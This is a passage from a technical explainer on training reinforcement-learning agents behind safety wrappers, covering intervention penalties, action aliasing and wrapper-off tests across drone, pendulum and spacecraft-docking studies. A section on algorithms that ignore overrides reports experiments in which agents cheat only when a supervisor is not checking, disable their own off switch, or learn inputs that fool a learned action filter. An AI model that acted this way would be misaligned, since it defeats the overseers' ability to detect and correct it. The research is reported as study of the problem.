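|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, ordinary reward | (s, a, r, s′) | action +2.00, reward 4.37 | action +2.00, reward 3.00 |
| Proposed action, intervention penalty p | (s, a, r − p, s′) | action +2.00, reward 3.37 | action +2.00, reward 2.00 |
| Executed action, ordinary reward | (s, φ(s,a), r, s′) | action +0.74, reward 4.37 | action −2.00, reward 3.00 |

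In every row, r is the reward for the executed action and s′ is the state that the vehicle really reached.

**Proposed action with the ordinary reward.** These records describe the filtered environment accurately, and the agent can learn from them how to do the task with the wrapper's help. It cannot learn how much room the vehicle needs to stop, because no record contains a crash or a state that leads to one. With the minimal-change filter, every proposal from 0.74 to 2 m/s² produces the same reward and next state, an effect known as action aliasing. Simplex switching gives the agent a little more information. A proposal of 2 m/s² triggers the brakes and earns 3 points, while a proposal of 0.74 m/s² passes the monitor and earns 4.37. The unsafe proposal earns less only because braking happens to slow down this task.

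**Proposed action with an intervention penalty.** With the penalty, proposing 2 m/s² earns less than proposing 0.74 m/s² under either override, so the agent can learn to avoid unsafe proposals without crashing. It learns the wrapper's boundary, which may differ from the true one. If the engineers assumed the brakes were half as strong as they are, the wrapper would keep too much distance, and the agent would learn to do the same.

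The penalty can be constant or can depend on the size of the correction. A constant penalty is the same for a proposal of 0.75 m/s² as for one of 2 m/s², so it gives the agent no indication that the first was nearly acceptable. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract α‖a − φ(s,a)‖², the squared size of the correction times a weight α, and report that this worked best in their experiments. For the vehicle with α = 1, the penalty is 1.58 points for the filter's correction of 1.26 m/s² and 16 points for the simplex correction of 4 m/s². Under the filter, a proposal of 0.75 m/s² receives almost no penalty.

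They also give a reason to expect safe behaviour from this method. The agent could have proposed whatever action the wrapper would execute and avoided the penalty, so an optimal policy never triggers an intervention. But training may stop short of an optimal policy, and they point out that the trained policy is not guaranteed to always propose safe actions.

**Executed action with the ordinary reward.** This record describes the vehicle's motion accurately, since accelerating at 0.74 m/s² from this state covers 4.37 m in a second. The agent can learn from the wrapper's choices as it would from an expert's. But the record omits the agent's proposal of 2 m/s², so nothing in it discourages the agent from proposing that again. A neural network that estimates rewards has to extrapolate to accelerations it has never seen. In one second the vehicle covers 3 m if it brakes fully, 4 m if it coasts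 and 4.37 m at 0.74 m/s². Extrapolating from these distances gives 5 m at 2 m/s², which is correct for that second but does not show that a crash follows.

Recording the executed action causes another problem for on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which assume that the current policy chose the actions in the data. Suppose the policy's proposals have a mean of 1.7 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.3. A proposal of 2 m/s² is ordinary, but 0.74 m/s² is more than three standard deviations from the mean, so the policy would almost never choose it. Lowering the mean by less than 0.02 m/s² makes 0.74 m/s² a fifth more likely, and at that point PPO, with its usual settings, stops learning from the record until the next batch of data.

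### Which record works best

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared these choices using five versions of learning algorithms, each with ten random seeds. The main test was a simulated drone that had to hold its position in a vertical plane. Agents trained with the intervention penalty had the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and they did better than the average of agents trained without any protection.

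Recording the executed action helped when the wrapper made the smallest possible correction but hurt when the wrapper substituted a random safe action. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that a random replacement is further from anything the policy would have chosen. They recommend recording the executed action only with off-policy algorithms. Recording both the executed action and the penalised proposal gave much the same pattern as recording the executed action alone.

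The 2022 pendulum experiments by Hamilton and colleagues support the same conclusion. PPO agents that learned from executed actions averaged 851 points out of 1,000 with the wrapper on, and it intervened in about 28 of the 200 steps. PPO agents that learned from their proposals scored 988 and needed no interventions. Agents trained with the off-policy algorithm SAC scored about 984 whether they learned from executed actions or proposals. In a harder task, docking one spacecraft with another in two dimensions, no PPO agent that learned from executed actions succeeded. Those that learned from their proposals succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts with the ordinary reward and 88 per cent with the penalty.

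Practice is still divided on which action the agent should learn from. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that the critic, the network that estimates the value of actions, should learn from the executed action, not only the proposed one. Eisele and colleagues use an off-policy algorithm, so that advice should apply, but they record the proposed action and subtract the size of the correction from the reward. They store the executed action separately, as data for the model that predicts how the machine moves. This makes sense because that model must be trained on what the machine did, while the penalty can only discourage a proposal that is recorded.

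All of these records describe what happened. Engineers can also add the simulated outcome of the action the wrapper blocked, which gives the agent evidence about crashes without causing any.

### Removing unsafe actions beforehand

The engineer can avoid the question of what to record by letting the agent propose only safe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues call this preemptive shielding, and they call it post-posed shielding when the shield instead corrects an unsafe action after the agent proposes it.

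Suppose the vehicle can choose only accelerations of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 m/s². At 10 m and 4 m/s, anything above 0.74 m/s² is unsafe, which leaves −2, −1 and 0. If the policy gives the five actions probabilities of 10, 10, 20, 30 and 30 per cent, the wrapper removes the last two and scales up the others to 25, 25 and 50 per cent. The agent picks one of the remaining actions and the vehicle executes it, so the proposed and executed actions are always the same.

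This method requires the wrapper to check every action at every step, whereas correcting afterwards requires one check and, if necessary, one replacement. The learning algorithm also has to accept a set of available actions that changes between steps. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) note in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that correcting afterwards works with any algorithm but may bias the learning signal.

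Continuous actions are harder to restrict because there is no list from which to remove the unsafe ones. Krasowski and colleagues tried rescaling the agent's range of actions to fit inside the safe range, but their method requires the two ranges to have the same centre. The vehicle's full range is −2 to 2 m/s² and its safe range is −2 to 0.74, so the method could allow only −0.74 to 0.74 at most, which would rule out hard braking. If the vehicle then accelerated at 0.74 m/s², full braking would be the only safe action a second later, and no range centred on zero would contain only safe actions.

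Alshiekh and colleagues recognised early that if a shield corrects actions after the agent proposes them, and the agent receives the ordinary reward for an unsafe proposal, unsafe proposals may well be part of its optimal policy. They did not consider this a problem, because the shield always substitutes a safe action and "the agent never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions". If the agent is punished instead, unsafe actions may still remain in its final policy. They concluded that in both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

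Removing unsafe actions beforehand does not teach the agent to avoid them either. In the example, the policy gave 60 per cent of its probability to unsafe accelerations. The wrapper deletes these before the agent chooses, so the training records never include a penalty for them.

### Fewer violations during training

The most reliable benefit of training with a wrapper is that the agent breaks far fewer rules while it learns. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this on a simulated Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone. The drone had five seconds to fly a figure of eight, making 50 decisions a second, and earned up to one point per step for staying close to the path. Its position limits were 5 per cent tighter than the path. The wrapper was a predictive filter that planned 20 steps ahead.

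They changed the training in three ways: the filter corrected every action, the agent received a penalty for each correction, and every episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. They trained five PPO agents with each combination of these changes and tested them all from the same 100 starting points. They also compared the full method with ordinary training in which the agent received a constant penalty for each violation.

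| Training method | Return with the filter on (maximum 250) | Training steps that broke a limit | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| Filter, safe starts and correction penalty (α = 1) | 214.1 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |

The fall in violations is large, but the task exaggerates it, because without a filter the reward encourages the drone to cross the limits. The remaining 0.22 per cent occurred because the filter was allowed to exceed a limit slightly, with a penalty, when it could not find a plan that met every limit. The final return was only about 4 points higher than the best ordinary agent's, while returns varied by about 14 points in either direction.

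They also trained agents in a more detailed simulation, with random variations and added noise, and flew them on a real Crazyflie. Agents trained with the filter and α = 1 broke a limit on 6.3 per cent of training steps, against 47.7 per cent for agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. On the real drone, with the filter on in every flight, the first group scored 316 out of 375 and the second scored 264. Agents that had trained without the filter but were penalised for violations scored 312, so a well-chosen penalty gave most of the performance gain. In simulation, agents that had trained with the filter and a small correction penalty performed very badly when the filter was off.

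### Faster learning, and its limits

A wrapper can also shorten training because the agent spends no time in states it should never enter. Simulated drones trained with the filter and safe starts reached 80 per cent of their final return in a tenth of the steps that ordinary training needed, and passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps. Some of the gain came from the safe starts, which Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found improved learning significantly on their own.

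The filter cut the number of steps needed to reach a return of 200 by a factor of 2.5, but it made each step about five times slower, so training took roughly twice as much computing time. In the more detailed simulation, where the physics took up most of the time, the filter added only about 14 per cent to the time per step. On a real machine, which cannot run faster than real time, the number of steps matters most.

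Pranger and Könighofer tested preemptive shielding on two small grid worlds in 2026, with five runs of each training method. In one, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava and has a 10 per cent chance of sliding. The shield computes each action's risk, the probability of ending up in the lava if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. It removes every action whose risk exceeds 1 per cent or, in other runs, 0.1 per cent. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. Agents without a shield eventually earned reasonable rewards but fell into the lava throughout training.

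The difference was larger in the second world, where the agent had to reach a goal without meeting a patrolling adversary. The shield allowed no risk, even if the adversary moved in the worst possible way. Shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal, while unshielded agents never learned to avoid the adversary and their rewards stayed low.

These conditions favour a shield. The software generated the shield's model directly from the game, so the model was correct, and the shield encoded from the start what the other agents had to learn by falling into lava. An engineer who has such a model gains a real advantage, but this result is only weak evidence of how fast an agent would learn with a rough one.

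The advantage also shrinks with more data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Shielded methods did better than unshielded ones when data were scarce, but the two tended to perform similarly with enough data.

Results in other tasks are mixed. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* reports that a filter sped up SAC on the simulated Circle task but helped less on Goal, where final returns were nearly identical with and without the filter. In 2017 experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents learned faster in a water tank task and a driving task, but a shield made no difference to performance in the Atari game Seaquest. In the docking task of Hamilton and colleagues, PPO agents trained with a wrapper and a penalty learned at about the same rate as agents that had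 no wrapper and were penalized for actual violations.

Hamilton and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with claims of faster learning. When they tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning from the original code, they found unequal comparisons. Some studies gave easier starting states only to the safe method, and others tuned only the safe method and left the ordinary algorithm at its default settings. After they corrected these differences, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

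## Why an agent trained with a wrapper may not learn to be safe itself

An agent learns from the consequences of its actions. A wrapper changes only the consequences of dangerous actions, so the agent's experience is least informative where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Safe and unsafe proposals earn the same

Let q(s,a) be the return an agent can expect if it proposes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. In the filtered environment

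q(s,a) = r(s, φ(s,a)) + γ E[v(s′)],

where s′ is the state that follows the executed action φ(s,a), v(s′) is the return expected from there, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for slightly less. The proposal a appears on the right only inside φ(s,a). A filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so proposing φ(s,a) directly leads to the same executed action, and

q(s,a) = q(s, φ(s,a)).

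An unsafe proposal therefore earns the same reward as the safe action that replaces it. For example, the vehicle 10 m from the wall at 4 m/s earns the same reward for every proposal from 0.74 to 2 m/s². Without the wrapper, these proposals have very different results. If the vehicle accelerates at 1 m/s² for a second and then brakes fully, it still hits the wall at 1.7 m/s. If the policy proposes 2 m/s² every second, the vehicle hits the wall at about 7.5 m/s. With the wrapper on, the same policy stops the vehicle at the wall and earns as much reward as one that proposes the right acceleration every time.

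One second later, only full braking is safe, so the filter applies it whatever the agent proposes. The tie in value now extends to every proposal from −2 to 2 m/s², so the agent gets no information about the most important decision of the episode.

Even when a safe and an unsafe proposal earn the same reward, exploration can lead the agent towards unsafe proposals. Suppose the agent draws its proposals from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s², and consider only the distance covered in the first second, which is 4 + a/2 metres for an executed acceleration a. Proposals below 0.74 m/s² earn less than a proposal of exactly 0.74, and proposals above it earn no more. Raising the mean of the distribution therefore increases the expected reward at a rate of half the probability that a proposal falls below 0.74. That rate is 0.25 when the mean is 0.74 and less than 0.001 when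 the mean is 1.7. Learning therefore raises the mean into the unsafe range, and this effect fades only when nearly every proposal is unsafe. Without the wrapper, crashes would push the mean back down, but with it nothing does.

### Penalties that never apply and states that never occur

Subtracting 100 points for hitting the wall does not prevent this if the wrapper works, because no training episode contains a collision and the penalty is never applied. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points or deleting it would not change the training data, so the trained policy would be the same too.

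Real wrappers let a few violations through, as the drone filter of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did. A penalty would apply on those steps, but they are unrepresentative of the violations an unprotected drone would commit.

The agent also never visits states outside the safe set during training. If the wrapper drops out and the vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s², it reaches 5 m and 6 m/s. The policy network still outputs an acceleration there, but the agent has no training experience in that state. In this particular state, the lack of practice makes no difference because no action can prevent the crash.

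A cautious wrapper keeps the agent out of states from which it could still recover. If the engineers assume half the real braking power, the wrapper keeps a vehicle moving at 4 m/s at least 8 m from the wall, although 4 m would be enough. The agent then has no experience of being between 4 and 8 m away at that speed. An alert driver could stop from there, but an agent that drifts into this band without its wrapper has to extrapolate. Shrinking the safe set to allow for an uncertain model therefore enlarges the region where the agent has no experience.

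### Action aliasing and the policy gradient

Many learning algorithms train a critic together with an actor, the network that chooses the actions, and shift the actor towards actions that the critic rates more highly. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, work out what a minimal-change filter does to this process. For an actor that always picks the same action in a given state, the direction of improvement is

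∇J = E[∇π(s) · ∇q(s,a)],

where J is the expected return, ∇π(s) is how the actor's output changes with its weights, and ∇q(s,a) is how the critic's estimate changes with the action.

If the engineer treats the filter as part of the environment, the critic learns the value of the agent's proposed actions. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the critic's correct estimate is the same for all unsafe actions that the filter maps to the same point on the boundary of the safe range. They call this effect of action aliasing a flat-lining critic. For the vehicle, ∇q is zero at every proposed action above 0.74 m/s², so it gives the actor no direction for improvement.

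The alternative is to treat the filter as the last layer of the policy. The critic then rates only executed actions, so it is not flat, but the learning signal has to pass back through the filter:

∇J = E[∇π(s) · ∇φ(s,a) · ∇q(s,φ(s,a))].

The extra factor ∇φ is how much the executed action changes with the proposed action. It is zero for proposals above 0.74 m/s², because the filter's output is constant there.

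With several action dimensions, only part of the signal disappears. For the robot with velocity commands, whose filter limits only its speed towards a wall, the derivative of the filter is the matrix I − nnᵀ/‖n‖², where n points away from the wall. This matrix preserves changes in velocity along the wall and removes changes in approach speed, so the robot can keep learning how fast to move along the wall but gets no signal about how fast to approach it. In a corner, where two walls limit the robot at once, both signals can vanish.

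In principle, treating the filter as part of the environment and treating it as part of the policy have the same best achievable return. For algorithms such as Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), which draws actions from a probability distribution and learns a value only for each state, the two treatments also produce identical updates. They differ for actors that pick a single action, such as those trained by Twin-delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (TD3). When the filter is part of the environment, the critic has to learn the flat region from data, and an imperfect critic keeps some slope there that may happen to point the right way. When the filter is part of the policy, its formula always makes the slope there zero. Markgraf and colleagues found that the environment version of TD3 clearly did better in three of their four tasks, while several runs of the policy version failed to converge.

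They also show the flat region in a single state of a simulated drone. They trained a critic on random actions, then updated a policy for 50 steps in the direction of improvement. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action, which was safe. With the filter in the environment, the policy settled on an unsafe action, and the filter's corrected version of that action was not the best one either. A policy that starts on the flat part can get stuck there even though a better and safer action exists.

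### What an intervention penalty changes

Penalising the squared size of the correction with any positive weight w makes the safe proposal φ(s,a) worth w‖a − φ(s,a)‖² more than the unsafe proposal a, whereas the two were equally valuable without the penalty. For the vehicle, the value of a proposal a above 0.74 m/s² now changes with a at a rate of −2w(a − 0.74), so lowering a towards the safe range always increases its value.

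The penalty's slope is zero at the limit, so a small weight does little against the push from exploration. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.3, the calculated mean that earns the most is 1.07 m/s² with w = 0.1, and 86 per cent of proposals are unsafe. With w = 1 the mean is 0.75 m/s² and about half are unsafe, and with w = 10 it is 0.42 m/s² and 14 per cent are unsafe. The penalty makes a safe proposal better than the unsafe one it replaces, but the agent chooses a distribution of proposals rather than a single one.

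A penalty can also fail if the override gives the agent a benefit it could not get by itself. Suppose the vehicle's agent can choose only accelerations of −2, 0 and 2 m/s², while the filter can apply any value. The agent's best safe choice is 0, which earns 4 points in the first second. Proposing 2 makes the filter apply 0.74 and earns 4.37. The unsafe proposal is therefore better over that second unless the penalty exceeds 0.37 points. If the penalty is a weight times the squared correction, that weight must be above about 0.24. Similarly, if the wrapper has a better sensor than the agent, the agent may earn more by driving fast and accepting the penalty for each correction than by slowing down to allow for its own worse sensor.

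Markgraf and colleagues measured the effect in four simulated tasks. The agents had to balance a pendulum, hold a drone in position, steer a robot called the seeker to a goal past three obstacles, and run a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives the average number of interventions per test episode when the filter is in the environment, over seven training runs with ten test seeds each. The counts appear to be capped at 200 for the pendulum and drone and at 100 for the seeker.

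| Task and algorithm | No penalty | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, TD3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Pendulum, A2C | 170.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50.8 | 38.7 |
| Drone, TD3 | 194.2 | 170.1 | 64.2 | 65.6 | 45.9 |
| Drone, A2C | 199.9 | 161.6 | 98.3 | 64.0 | 80.2 |
| Seeker, TD3 | 83.9 | 85.6 | 80.0 | 94.0 | 97.5 |
| Seeker, A2C | 56.9 | 66.4 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
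| Building, TD3 | 17.2 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Building, A2C | 17.5 | 12.6 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 2.2 |

The penalty works as intended in the building task and mostly in the drone task, though even the best drone policies still needed about 46 corrections per episode. The TD3 pendulum agents, however, needed no correction even without the penalty, and a penalty weight of 2 lowered their average return from −11.5 to −45.5. In the seeker task, a larger penalty led to more interventions, up to the apparent maximum, and the A2C agents' return fell from −19 to −56. The shortest path in that task runs close to the obstacles, and Markgraf and colleagues attribute these results to the difficulty of weighing performance against safety. That explains the lower return better than it explains the extra interventions.

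A reward penalty cannot repair the version with the filter inside the policy, because the zero lies in ∇φ. One existing remedy adds the squared correction directly to the quantity that the actor minimises. That pulls unsafe proposals to the edge of the safe range but no further, and it takes no account of later corrections. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates the total future penalty of a proposal,

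q_pen(s,a) = w‖a − φ(s,a)‖² + γ E[q_pen(s′,a′)],

where a′ is the next proposal. The actor then follows the ordinary signal minus the gradient of q_pen, which bypasses the filter and can move proposals well inside the safe range. In each of the four tasks, at least one of the two remedies matched or beat the environment version with a penalty, although training took 3 to 12 times as long as it did with the filter in the environment.

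Agents can earn similar returns even when some propose unsafe actions more often than others. In the drone task with w = 2, TD3 agents trained with the second critic earned a return of −44.3 and needed 135 interventions per episode, while those trained with the ordinary penalty earned −42.8 and needed 46.

### Passing the learning signal through the wrapper

Simplex switching blocks the signal more completely than a minimal-change filter. Once the backup controller takes over, no small change in the proposal affects the executed action in any direction. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, replace the switch with a gradual blend. Sha, who helped to design Simplex, is a co-author. Their method, AutoSafe, executes

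(1 − λ)·(proposed action) + λ·(backup action), with λ = (e^{p(1−m)} − 1)/(e^p − 1).

Here m is the safety margin, scaled to be 1 well inside the safe set and 0 at its boundary, and p sets how late and how sharply the backup takes over. The agent learns p together with its policy. Halfway to the boundary, λ is 0.38 if p is 1 and 0.08 if p is 5. If the monitor detects an imminent violation, λ goes to 1 and the backup has full control.

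With blending, a change in the proposal changes the executed action by 1 − λ times as much, so the learning signal weakens gradually and disappears only when λ reaches 1. For example, suppose p = 1 and the vehicle, at 10 m and 4 m/s, is at half margin. A proposal of 2 m/s² becomes 0.49 m/s² and a proposal of 0.74 m/s² becomes −0.29 m/s², so the agent can still tell them apart. Blending also scales the agent's random exploration by 1 − λ, so the agent explores less as it nears the boundary.

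Cao and colleagues tested AutoSafe on four simulated tasks with five runs each and recorded no violations. On the three-dimensional drone task, AutoSafe earned an average return of 741, while simplex switching earned 17.5 and had 50 violations. On a simpler task, controlling blood glucose, simplex switching earned a slightly higher return (−124 against −131).

Another experiment tracked how much agents relied on the backup during training. A cart had to balance a pole at a target position while the backup always steered towards position zero. With targets of 0.1 and 0.2 m, agents trained with simplex switching needed fewer interventions at first, but the decline stopped after about 20,000 steps, and the critic's errors rose sharply. Agents trained with the blend relied less and less on the backup. So did agents in three runs on a real cart and pole.

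This is good evidence that a clearer learning signal reduces reliance on the backup, but weaker evidence that the policy would be safe alone, because the main results all come from runs with the safety mechanism on. The agent can also come to depend on the blending itself. To make the vehicle accelerate at 0.4 m/s² in the half-margin example, the agent must propose 1.86 m/s², because the blend pulls the command towards full braking. Without the blend, the vehicle accelerates at 1.86 m/s² and can no longer stop before the wall.

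### Algorithms that ignore overrides

All of these difficulties arise when the learning algorithm records or adjusts the agent's proposals. Some theory suggests that an algorithm that learns from the executed action might avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied how to stop agents that a human operator sometimes interrupts from learning to avoid or seek interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the goal as a learned policy whose expected value is the same whether or not interruptions happened in training, so that the policy would still be optimal if they stopped. If a wrapper's interventions are treated as interruptions, an agent that meets this goal would not depend on the wrapper.

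Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the theory to any rule that changes the agent's actions. The outcome depends on what the algorithm tries to satisfy:

- Q-learning estimates an action's value from its reward and the best action available next. It converges to the best policy for the environment without overrides.
- Sarsa uses the value of the action that comes next. If that is the action the policy would have chosen, the result is the same as with Q-learning. If it is the action after the override, the agent allows for future overrides but ignores the one that may happen now.
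- Evolution strategies try many variations of a policy and favour those that earn the most, so they take every override into account.

In one experiment, an agent in a small environment chose between a real task and a simulated one. Completing the task honestly earned 2 points in the real task and 0 in the simulated one, and exploiting a flaw earned one point more in either. Whenever the agent entered the real task, a supervisor simulated its policy, and if the policy cheated in simulation, the supervisor aborted the episode with a 3-point penalty. Q-learning chose the real task, cheated and was caught. The version of Sarsa that allows for future overrides chose the simulated task and cheated there. Evolution strategies behaved honestly in simulation and cheated in the real task. All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave the same result.

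Langlois and Everitt consider algorithms that ignore overrides arguably preferable, because the supervisor can at least see their cheating. An algorithm that accounts for overrides can benefit from states where they are rarer. In another test, agents trained with such algorithms disabled their own off switch. Langlois and Everitt also describe an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to find inputs that fooled a learned action filter, which could also happen with wrappers that are neural networks.

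The proof that Q-learning learns what would be best without the wrapper requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, and an action counts only if the machine executes it. A safety wrapper stops the machine from executing unsafe actions. In the vehicle example, the machine never accelerates at 2 m/s² from 10 m and 4 m/s, so the estimate for that action keeps its initial value.

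That starting value can then determine which action the agent proposes, even though the agent has learned nothing about the wall. Suppose Q-learning keeps a separate estimate for each action and starts them all at zero. If every reward is positive, the actions that the vehicle executes soon have higher estimates than the others, and the agent settles on a safe proposal. If every reward is negative, as in tasks with a penalty at each step, the actions that are never executed stay at zero, which is now the highest estimate, and the agent goes on proposing 2 m/s² indefinitely.

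As Langlois and Everitt point out, if the proposed action is recorded instead, the override becomes part of the environment. Q-learning then learns to account for the wrapper, which brings back the tie. The theorems also concern agents that store values in a table, so they are only a rough guide to algorithms that use neural networks.

### Why dependence is not inevitable

When safe and unsafe proposals earn the same reward, other factors determine which the agent learns to make, and these often favour safety. The most important is the task. If the best behaviour lies well inside the safe set, as in balancing a pendulum, the agent can learn to stay there from the reward alone. The override may also reduce the reward, as simplex braking does when the vehicle earns points for progress. The reward may also depend on the proposal itself. If the engineer penalises the energy that the proposed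 acceleration would use, 0.74 m/s² becomes better than 2 m/s².

Chance also affects whether the policy learns to propose safe actions. Policy networks often start with outputs near zero, which are gentle commands on many machines, and the policy may stay there where every proposal has the same value. If the critic has not learned this flat region accurately, its errors may push the policy toward safer proposals or equally away from them.

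In the pendulum experiments of Markgraf and colleagues, which used the same filter and no penalty, agents trained with TD3 triggered an average of 0.01 interventions per episode, and agents trained with A2C triggered 170. An episode without interventions would have gone the same way with the wrapper off, so the TD3 agents kept the pendulum safe by themselves in nearly all test episodes.

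## Testing the agent with the wrapper switched off

Agents that train behind the same filter can differ so much that an engineer has to test whether a particular agent depends on its wrapper. The direct way is the wrapper-off test, in which the engineer freezes the trained policy and runs it in simulation with the wrapper disabled, so that the machine executes whatever the policy proposes.

A policy that fails this test needs its wrapper, but training with the wrapper may not be the cause, because a policy trained without one might behave just as badly. To find out, researchers need to train policies with and without a wrapper, then test both kinds with the wrapper on and off. The difference between a policy's results with the wrapper on and off shows how much it needs the wrapper. Comparing the two kinds of policy with the wrapper off shows how training with it affected their learning.

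Nothing else should differ between the runs. Every policy should start from the same set of states, since an easy start can hide a bad policy. Each training method also needs several random seeds, which set a network's initial weights and its exploration, because agents that differ only in seed can turn out very differently. Hamilton and colleagues cite earlier work that calls for at least five seeds, and they used ten.

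The number of test runs limits what the test can detect. An agent that fails in 3 per cent of runs still has about one chance in 20 of getting through 100 runs without a failure. The engineer counts successes and violations both with the wrapper off and with it on. When it is on, the engineer also counts interventions and measures the size of each correction. Recording how long each episode lasted also helps, because an agent that crashes early has less time to break other rules.

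### 880 agents on three tasks

Hamilton and colleagues applied this test on a large scale in 2022, using a pendulum task and spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions. In docking, a spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 m from a target and has up to 1,000 steps to come within 20 m of it at less than 0.2 m/s. Arriving faster counts as a crash. The spacecraft must also keep to a speed limit that falls from about 0.5 m/s at 150 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m. Breaking this limit does not end the episode, so an agent can still dock after exceeding it for most of the approach.

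For each of the two docking tasks, they tested 40 configurations, combining two algorithms (PPO and SAC), four wrappers and five training methods. The wrappers were simplex switching and the minimal-change filter, each with an explicit or an implicit monitor. Two training methods used no wrapper, one with the ordinary reward and one with a penalty for each violation. The other three used a wrapper, with the ordinary reward, with an intervention penalty, or with the executed action recorded. The pendulum added eight configurations, since it had only one wrapper, implicit simplex switching, and no training method with a penalty for violations. They trained ten agents with different seeds for each of the 88 configurations, 880 in total, and tested each trained agent 100 times with the wrapper on and 100 times with it off.

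In these experiments, agents sometimes became dependent on the wrapper. On the pendulum, PPO agents that trained behind the wrapper with the ordinary reward scored just as well with it off. Those that learned from executed actions depended on it. Without the wrapper, their average score fell from 851 points to 307, and they dropped the pendulum after about 65 of the 200 steps.

SAC agents with the ordinary reward also kept the pendulum up almost perfectly. With the wrapper off, their episodes lasted 199.8 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 6.1, which is what a single fall after seven steps in 1,000 episodes would produce. A test of one agent over 100 episodes would probably have missed that fall.

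The clearest fall came in two-dimensional docking with PPO and implicit simplex switching. The table gives averages per episode for all five training methods.

| Training method | Success, wrapper on | Success, wrapper off | Interventions, wrapper on | Violations, wrapper off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wrapper, ordinary reward | 73% | 27% | 191 | 144 |
| No wrapper, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
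| Wrapper, ordinary reward | 92% | 34% | 137 | 148 |
| Wrapper, intervention penalty | 73% | 46% | 108 | 148 |
| Wrapper, executed action recorded | 2% | 0% | 456 | 90 |

When agents had trained behind the wrapper with the ordinary reward, they docked in 92 per cent of attempts with the wrapper on and 34 per cent with it off. Hamilton and colleagues classify this as dependence and state that it can arise only in agents that trained with a wrapper. They also found it less likely when the wrapper's interventions reduced the agent's reward.

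### The comparison with agents that never had a wrapper

The first row of the table does not fit that account. Agents trained without a wrapper also did much worse with it off, succeeding 27 per cent of the time against 73 per cent with it on. By the on-and-off criterion, they depended on a wrapper they had not trained with. With the wrapper off, agents trained with it docked slightly more often than agents trained without it.

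The difference between 27 and 34 per cent could easily be due to chance. The count of 880 includes a separate group of unwrapped agents for each of the four wrappers. With the wrapper off, these four groups differ only by chance, yet they docked in 47, 37, 27 and 20 per cent of attempts. Their average is 33 per cent, almost the same as for the agents that had trained behind implicit simplex switching. In this case, the wrapper-off test shows that the agents need help but provides no evidence that the wrapper made them worse.

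Neither the averages nor the standard deviations show how the ten agents in a group differ. Each docking attempt either succeeds or fails, so the standard deviation follows from the average. A success rate of 34 per cent gives a standard deviation of 0.47 whether every agent docks a third of the time or three agents nearly always dock and the rest almost never do. Hamilton and colleagues take the wide spread of the wrapper-off results as a sign that only some of the agents became dependent. The spread can't show this, but separate results for each agent would show whether it is true.

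The second row of the table shows that penalising violations made a difference. Agents trained without a wrapper but penalised for each violation docked in 93 per cent of attempts with the wrapper off and broke a limit on about one step per episode. The ordinary reward is given for getting closer and for docking and doesn't depend on the speed limit, so an agent trained on it has no reason to obey the limit, with or without a wrapper. The wrapper therefore can't have prevented the agent from learning to obey it.

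Success rates can also hide unsafe behaviour. In two-dimensional docking, PPO agents trained with explicit simplex switching and the ordinary reward succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts with the wrapper on and 83 per cent with it off. But with the wrapper off they broke a limit on about 155 steps of an average 230-step episode. Agents trained behind the same wrapper with an intervention penalty also docked in more than 80 per cent of attempts. They took three times as long, but broke a limit on only about 1.2 steps per episode.

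The return can also be misleading. In the same task, agents that learned from executed actions behind explicit simplex switching scored better with the wrapper off (−23) than with it on (−39). Their episodes lasted only 18 steps without the wrapper, compared with 371 with it, so they had less time to collect penalties.

We can learn little about dependence from the SAC agents in docking, because most groups of them docked in less than 6 per cent of attempts even with the wrapper on. Hamilton and colleagues explain that the rewards had been chosen with PPO in mind. Their finding that dependence is rarer with SAC therefore rests mainly on the pendulum, the easiest of the three tasks.

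### Where the intervention penalty worked

An intervention penalty prevented dependence behind some wrappers but not others. The next table gives per-episode averages for the PPO agents trained with this penalty. For comparison, agents that trained without a wrapper and were penalized for violations committed between 0.9 and 1.3 violations per episode in every group.

| Task and wrapper | Success, wrapper on | Success, wrapper off | Interventions, wrapper on | Violations, wrapper off |
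|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit simplex | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2D, implicit simplex | 73% | 46% | 108 | 148 |
| 2D, explicit filter | 93% | 80% | 199 | 153 |
| 2D, implicit filter | 95% | 77% | 205 | 156 |
| 3D, explicit simplex | 94% | 93% | 0 | 1.0 |
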